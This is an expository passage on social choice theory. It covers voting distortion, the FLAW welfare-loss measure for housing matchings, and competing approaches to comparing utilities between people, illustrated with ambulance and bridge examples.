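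An example with two voters and two candidates shows how distortion differs from FLAW. Ann votes for A, Bob votes for B, and the rule selects A. In the worst case, Ann's utility is 0.5 for each candidate, while Bob's is 0 for A and 1 for B. Total utility is then 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so the distortion is 3. Choosing by coin toss lowers it to 1.5. The FLAW is 0 for either candidate, because preferences over lotteries on two alternatives contain no information about intensity. Distortion therefore includes welfare lost for lack of information that goes beyond vNM preferences.

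The proofs have much in common, however. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove that the worst case always occurs when each voter gives the same utility to their top few candidates and zero to the others. This resembles the reduction to utilities near 0 and 1 in the proof for the random queue. The result leads to a fast method for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion for a given set of rankings. They also calculate the exact distortion of some well-known rules for up to five candidates. The exact values are much better than the earlier bounds, and a different rule sometimes comes out best.

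Metric distortion drops the assumption about sums and instead treats voters and candidates as points in an unknown space, where a voter's cost is the distance to the winner. If Ann is halfway between A and B, and Bob is exactly at B, choosing A costs three times as much as choosing B, and a coin toss costs twice as much on average. No rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3, and some rules guarantee exactly 3. For rules with randomness, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowers the best known guarantee to 2.1248, close to the proven lower limit of 2.11264. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery between two candidates is always enough to get below 3, though the proof guarantees only a tiny improvement.

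These constants are possible because distances, such as minutes of driving, have a common unit and a natural zero. Assumptions about how common different preferences are can also make constants possible. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) assumes that people's values for objects are drawn at random, instead of taking the worst case. The best possible distortion for mechanisms that use only rankings is then e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, however many people there are. Gonczarowski and Segev's bounds cover only the worst case, so they don't show how large a loss to expect in a typical housing lottery.

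### Calculating the loss from a given matching

A housing office that knows people's preferences may want to compute the FLAW of the matching it chose. It needs each person's utilities for the best and worst objects they could get in an efficient matching, and the highest total of normalized utilities. Each person's best object is their favourite, because they could be first in the queue. Once the best and worst utilities are known, standard algorithms find the highest total quickly.

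Finding the worst object looks much harder. Trying every possible queue is impractical even for 20 people, who can stand in more than two billion billion orders. Daniela Saban and Jay Sethuraman showed in 2015 that deciding whether a given person gets a given object in some efficient matching is NP-complete. A method for this problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of people would therefore lead to similarly fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones.

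Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this obstacle because they need only the worst object, not a full list. To find Ann's, their algorithm goes through the objects from her least favourite upwards and checks whether all the other people could simultaneously have objects they strictly prefer to the one being checked. The first object that passes is Ann's worst object. Each check is a standard matching problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

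Suppose Ann and Bob rank four objects W, X, Y, Z, while Carol and Dan rank them Y, Z, W, X.

- **Z fails.** Carol and Dan each prefer only Y to Z, and they cannot both have it.
- **Y fails.** It is Carol's favourite, so she prefers nothing to it.
- **X passes.** Bob can have W, Carol Y and Dan Z, and all three prefer these to X.

Ann's zero is therefore at X, although two objects are worse for her.

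An object that passes the test is always obtainable. If everyone else can be matched with objects they prefer to X, we can improve that matching until it is efficient without making anybody worse off. The others will still have objects they prefer to X, so X must go to Ann.

Conversely, Ann's worst obtainable object always passes. Let X be the worst object she can get in any efficient matching, and take an efficient matching where she gets it. Suppose Bob has an object that he likes less than X. If they swapped, Bob would gain, so Ann would lose, because the original matching was efficient. Now improve the new matching until it is efficient. Ann must still have something worse than X, since otherwise Bob would be better off than at the start and nobody would be worse off, which the efficiency of the original matching rules out. But then X was not her worst obtainable object, which is a contradiction.

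Other obtainable objects can fail the check. If three people all rank the objects in the order X, Y, Z, Ann can get Y by choosing second, but Y fails because the other two cannot both have X. This doesn't affect the result, since the algorithm has already stopped at Z. It therefore finds the end of Ann's scale without solving the NP-complete problem.

The algorithm gives the FLAW of one matching, such as the result of a particular draw. The FLAW of the random queue is an average over all possible draws. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, proved that calculating each person's exact probability of getting each object is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The expected inefficiency axiom lets an office estimate the average instead by simulating many draws and averaging their FLAWs.

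## Does giving everyone the same range compare people after all?

In the worst case for housing lotteries, Dan's original utilities for the four objects were almost equal, and normalization stretched them to the same range as everyone else's. Preferences over lotteries cannot show whether this was a mistake, because they do not reveal how much a person's whole range matters. FLAW nevertheless gives a move across Dan's range the same weight as a move across Ann's. Critics can object that this compares people without any evidence about how much each has at stake.

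Suppose a town must decide where to station its only ambulance. Bob is about to have a heart attack and cares about his probability of survival, which depends on the site. Ann is healthy and cares only about the expected number of minutes she will spend walking to a concert, which also depends on the site.

| Site | Minutes saved for Ann | Bob's chance of survival | Ann, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | FLAW |
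|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 6 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

These are the same preferences that Ann and Bob had over the original A, B and C, so FLAW selects C again. It ranks C above B, although moving the ambulance from B to C saves Ann six minutes and halves Bob's chance of survival. It also ranks site A, where Bob is certain to die, no lower than site B. If Ann cared enough about Bob to prefer B too, the frontier would contain only B, and Theorem 1 would give no number.

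Preferences can reveal the difference in stakes if we also ask about an outcome in which both people die. Suppose Ann would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to save the ten minutes. With this outcome as everyone's worst, relative utilitarianism gives A a total of 1, B 1.9999 and C about 1.5, so it selects B. FLAW still selects C because it ignores the added outcome, which is dominated. As in Arrow's example with z, ignoring that outcome discards the only evidence that one person has more at stake.

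### Assumed comparisons and implied ones

Dhillon and Mertens thought their theorem about relative utilitarianism disproved the view that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons. Baccelli argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022) that they were right about one kind of comparison but not another.

A theory can assume that people's utilities share a common unit, as anyone who adds up Ann's and Bob's original utilities must do.

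Other comparisons need no such assumption. C is six tenths of the way up Ann's range and halfway up Bob's, whatever zero and unit each of them uses, so C is higher on Ann's range than on Bob's. Relative utilitarianism uses such comparisons. For the case where preferences over lotteries are the only input, Baccelli describes the comparable quantities as shifts in probability between which a person is indifferent.

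Pairwise IIA prevents a rule from using these fractions, since they depend on each person's best and worst alternatives. Baccelli therefore argues that relaxing IIA escapes Arrow's theorem by allowing comparisons between people that the condition excludes, contrary to the common view that relaxing IIA is an alternative to comparing people. The Borda count, a voting method that scores an alternative by how many others each voter ranks below it, also relaxes IIA. It compares positions in people's rankings, which need not measure welfare. Baccelli concludes that any rule that respects Pareto without a dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other facts about them.

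Fleurbaey and the economist Peter Hammond dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli replies that the condition against dictators already excludes comparisons of names alone, so the remaining claim is informative.

By this standard, FLAW compares people. Gonczarowski and Segev do not assume a common unit, and every fraction in their formula comes from preferences. But the judgement that a tenth of Ann's range offsets a tenth of Bob's follows from anonymity and IIA together, as we saw in the canonical context, and not from the fractions themselves. Baccelli does not show that this judgement is wrong, and deliberately leaves open whether utilities scaled from 0 to 1 are a suitable ethical basis for social choice.

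### Equal influence

Defenders of equal ranges can reply that the ranges could be a way of giving everybody the same influence on the outcome, not a claim about feelings. In an election, each voter has one vote, although some care much more than others about the result. Somebody who wanted Bob's preferences to count for more would have to explain who decides whose interests are important, and a government might abuse the power to decide.

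This is a reasonable defence of a procedure for making decisions, but it is less convincing for a measure of welfare. An election result, for example, doesn't show how much harm the losing side suffered. If the equal ranges in the ambulance example express only a right to equal influence, the loss of 0.05 at site B measures how far the decision departs from a fair compromise between Ann's and Bob's preferences, but it doesn't show that the town would be worse off with the ambulance at B.

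Equal ranges also do not guarantee equal influence. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of ten designs for a bridge. Ann likes only the first design and finds the other nine equally bad. Bob likes designs 2 to 6 equally and finds the others equally bad. With equal ranges, the first six designs tie. But if we draw two designs at random, Ann prefers one of them in 20 percent of cases, and Bob does in 56 percent. His preferences therefore affect many more comparisons than hers.

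#### Equal variance

One remedy is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the person's mean. Variance is also half the average squared gap between two alternatives drawn at random, with repeats allowed. People with equal variance therefore have equally large stakes in a random comparison, where squaring gives large gaps extra weight. On the scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.3 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 5/3 makes the two equal, and the first design then wins.

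Variance, however, depends on how we list the alternatives. Designs 2 to 6 might be the same bridge in five colours that neither person cares about. If we list them as one design, each person likes one of six designs, the variances are equal on the scale from 0 to 1, and there is a tie again. Equal ranges avoid this problem because repeating an alternative doesn't change anyone's best or worst.

Equal variance doesn't solve the problem of unwanted alternatives either. For the original A, B and C, it makes one of Ann's points worth about 1.99 of Bob's, almost the same as the 2 that equal ranges give, so C is best. Adding D, which is worth −10 to Ann and 20 to Bob, reduces this to about 1.10, and B becomes best. Variance also changes when we add or remove an alternative in the middle of everyone's range, so equal variance violates the version of IIA that Gonczarowski and Segev use. The choice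 between equal ranges and equal variance therefore depends on whether one considers it worse to overlook how someone's preferences are spread or to let the list of alternatives affect the weights.

#### Noticeable differences

Another possible unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses this unit to defend comparisons between people. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that people's choices contain the necessary information, because they reveal how large an increase must be for a person to notice it.

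Luce and Raiffa's objection to counting steps of preference applies here too. The method also requires more than vNM preferences, which assume that people can compare any two lotteries, however small the difference between them.

### The cost of using the frontier

FLAW ignores alternatives like D because they are off the Pareto frontier, so it is sensitive to whether an alternative is just on or just off the frontier. The following calculation applies Gonczarowski and Segev's formula to Ann and Bob but does not come from their paper.

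Suppose they can choose between the original A, B and C and a fourth alternative, B′. It is worth −10 to Ann and almost exactly as much to Bob as B, which is worth 40 to him. The table shows the FLAW of each alternative as Bob's utility for B′ changes slightly:

| Bob's utility for B′ | A | B | C | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 40.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

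In the first two rows, B dominates B′, so Ann's worst outcome on the frontier is B. In the last row, B′ is Bob's favourite, so it is on the frontier. Ann's range then extends down to −10 and is twice as long, so each of her points counts half as much. B replaces C as the best alternative, and the loss from C rises from 0 to 0.10, twice the earlier loss from A.

Hardly anything about Ann and Bob has changed. In the last row, to get B′ instead of B, Bob would accept only about a 1 in 2,000 risk of ending up with A. C's loss stays close to 0.10 however small his preference for B′ becomes, then drops to 0 when the preference disappears. FLAW is therefore discontinuous in people's preferences. This discontinuity is more severe than the one in Chichilnisky's theorem, where society's ranking could jump while the totals behind it barely changed, because here the totals themselves jump.

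Every function that satisfies the six axioms has this problem, since all of them are multiples of FLAW. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms do not include continuity. The version that takes each person's worst alternative as the zero avoids the jump, but it has the drawback already seen with D. In all three rows, it gives C a loss of about 0.10 and makes B the best, because B′ sets the bottom of Ann's range whether or not it is dominated.

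In the last row, B′ is barely on the frontier. It beats B only if one of Ann's points counts for less than a thousandth of one of Bob's. We could ignore B′ by ruling out such extreme weights, but that would mean comparing Ann and Bob before calculating the measure that was supposed to compare them.

The jump also makes the measure hard to use. No survey could reliably distinguish a utility of 39.99 from one of 40.01, so an analyst could not tell whether choosing C caused Ann and Bob any loss. When an alternative is close to the edge of the frontier, it makes sense to calculate the losses both with and without it.

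### Gaining from a false report

If a group uses the measure to decide, people may be able to gain by misstating their preferences. In the example with B′, suppose Bob is indifferent between B and B′. If everyone reports honestly, FLAW selects C, which is halfway up Bob's range. If he claims a tiny preference for B′, FLAW selects B, which is as good for him as any option. The lie is almost impossible to detect, and he does not risk getting B′, because its loss is still 0.25.

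Under relative utilitarianism, people can gain from a different lie, namely hiding how much they dislike an alternative that nobody would choose. Suppose that D is available instead of B′. With honest reports, relative utilitarianism selects B. If Ann claims that D is no worse for her than B, her scale shrinks, and the rule selects C, which she prefers to B. The same lie has no effect on FLAW, since D is dominated either way.

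This matters less when the measure evaluates a decision the group has already made by other means. But a resident may still want the town's choice of bridge to look wasteful, so an analyst who relies on what people report about themselves has reason to check those reports against what they choose.

### Choosing a common unit

Utilitarians have long tried to justify comparisons between people, but Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that they never settled on a practical method for making utility measurements comparable. Caradonna and Raines's *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) starts from Luce and Raiffa's remark that we lack an "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities.

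They look for a standard change that can play this role. In an economy where everyone values each extra dollar equally whatever they have, we can give each person t more dollars and raise everybody's utility by t. Caradonna and Raines replace the dollars with any family of changes φₜ that behave like adding t units of something. Making no change adds 0 units, and adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. The changes provide a unit for a utility function u if

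u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. People's utilities are comparable if one family of changes provides a unit for all of them.

For Ann and Bob, the outcomes are the lotteries over A, B and C. Moving 11 percentage points of probability from A and 9 from B to C raises each person's utility by 1 percent of their range. If we adopt this change as the common unit, their ranges count equally, and C is best. Moving 8 points from A and 7 from B to C instead raises Ann's utility by 1 percent of her range and Bob's by half a percent of his. If we adopt this second change as the unit, Bob's range counts twice as much as Ann's, and B is best. Both changes benefit both people, and both can be described without referring to anyone's utility, so there is no objective reason to prefer one as the unit.

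Caradonna and Raines accept this conclusion. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash social welfare function all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the choice of common unit. For sufficiently varied groups of people with vNM preferences, every other possibility is a simple combination of these three. When several units are available, they say, choosing between them requires further economic or ethical considerations. They do not claim that the utilities measure what people feel.

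Their theory shows that people's utilities can consistently be treated as comparable, and it rules out some comparisons. If Ann's and Bob's preferences are exactly opposed, no change benefits both of them, so no common unit exists. Two people with the same preferences cannot have comparable utilities if one utility function is a nonlinear transformation of the other. But the theory is not evidence for equal ranges, since it also permits unequal ones in our example.

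### Separating welfare from attitudes to risk

Sen and Weymark objected that vNM utility need not measure welfare. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, responds by deriving a different measure of welfare from the same preferences over lotteries. He treats vNM utility as a mixture of a person's welfare and their attitude to risks in welfare, and tries to remove the attitude to risk.

His main assumption is that the attitude to risk is constant. If an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4 for certain. Welfare W and vNM utility U are then related by

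W = ln(ρU + 1)/ρ,

where ρ is a number that describes the attitude to risk. It is negative for people who dislike risks in welfare and positive for people who like them, and when it is zero, W equals U.

Dietrich next assumes that welfare can reach any level, however high or low. The limits of U then determine ρ. For example, if U has an upper limit but no lower one, ρ must be −1 divided by that limit, because welfare would otherwise have an upper limit too. Finally, he chooses a reference situation, such as the poverty line, where he sets each person's welfare to 0 and the rate at which it rises with small improvements to 1 per unit.

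In the example that illustrated Fleurbaey and Zuber's method, Bob counted as worse off than Ann at an income of $100 only because he disliked risk. If we keep the poverty line at $50 and allow any positive income, Dietrich's formula gives both of them a welfare of 50 × ln(100/50), or about 35. It gives them equal welfare whenever their incomes are equal, because their different attitudes to risk cancel out.

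The method still compares people. Dietrich acknowledges that the last step "effectively takes people to be welfare-wise similar at the reference point". He considers this step far from innocent, though sometimes defensible. The method also cannot replace FLAW for a choice between five bridges, because a finite list of alternatives cannot include unlimited levels of welfare.

Adding up this kind of welfare also forces the choice that Fleurbaey and Mongin identified between the Pareto principle for lotteries and vNM preferences for society. Adding up the sure levels of welfare that people find as good as their lotteries satisfies only the Pareto principle, while adding up everyone's expected welfare gives society vNM preferences but violates the Pareto principle. Gonczarowski and Segev require both, so they could not use Dietrich's measure unless everyone were neutral towards risks in welfare.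 Dietrich suggests that society should adopt the average of its members' attitudes to risk, which also means giving up the Pareto principle for lotteries.

### Letting people weigh one another

People compare their own interests with other people's whenever they give to charity or make a sacrifice for somebody. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) proposes using these comparisons to set society's weights. A social outcome consists of a separate outcome for each person, and people can have preferences about what happens to others.

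Under Mori's first axiom, individual sovereignty, society must follow a person's preferences when choosing between two lotteries that differ only in what happens to that person. For example, it must not force passengers to wear seat belts if only their own safety is at stake and they prefer not to. If people also don't care how their own outcomes are correlated with those of others, and society has vNM preferences, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the utilities that people get from their own outcomes. What people want for others can affect only the weights.

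To find the weights, Mori assumes that everyone gives some weight to everybody else and agrees with each person about what is good for that person. If Ann would give up her ten minutes to raise Bob's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, but not by less, she counts his range as worth 100 of hers. If Bob would give up at most a quarter of a percentage point of that chance to save her the ten minutes, he counts his range as worth 400 of hers. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(100 × 400) = 200. With these weights, site B is by far the best place for the ambulance.

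The rule depends on the axiom that when a decision affects only some people, society's preferences depend only on how everybody regards those people. If the ambulance decision affects only Ann and Bob, other residents' views about those two affect the weights, but their views about anyone else do not.

This method uses evidence about stakes that FLAW ignores, and that evidence consists entirely of preferences. But it rewards selfishness, because the weight on Bob's range rises if he would not give up even a thousandth of a percentage point for Ann. Mori also calls the assumption of universal altruism strong. And the rule does not satisfy Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so society may reject something that everyone prefers when their concern for others is included. Mori reports that Eden and Piacquadio (2026) kept the Pareto condition and reached the opposite extreme, a model in which what people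 want for others almost entirely determines social welfare.

### Rough comparisons

We may be able to compare people without finding an exact rate of exchange. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls this example and develops a theory of approximate comparisons. He considers combinations of a psychological type, which includes a person's beliefs and desires, and a physical state, such as their health and wealth. Only some pairs of combinations are comparable. A healthy person in safety is better off than one who is dying in a concentration camp, whatever their personalities, but there may be no answer to which of two people in similar circumstances is better off.

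Pivato suggests several sources for these judgements. People who remember being unhappy at school can compare their present selves with a past self who had different tastes and beliefs. When they choose an education or decide to have therapy, they compare several people they might become. One could also use feelings of envy and pity, or assume that each of us can judge people similar to ourselves and link these local judgements into a chain.

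*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows that even weak comparisons can reduce the Pareto frontier to a small set of acceptable outcomes. The ambulance example is an easy case because site B is best whenever Bob's range counts for more than 1.2 times Ann's, and most people would agree that his life matters far more than 1.2 times as much as ten minutes of her time. FLAW's exact weights select C, which is best only if Bob's range counts for between 0.8 and 1.2 times Ann's.

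According to Pivato, the cases that remain undecided may have a true comparison that we do not know, or they may have none. Either way, rough comparisons generally do not produce a single number. If we knew only that Bob's range counted for between half and twice as much as Ann's, we could not rule out A, B or C, and A's average loss would be between 0 and 1/3.
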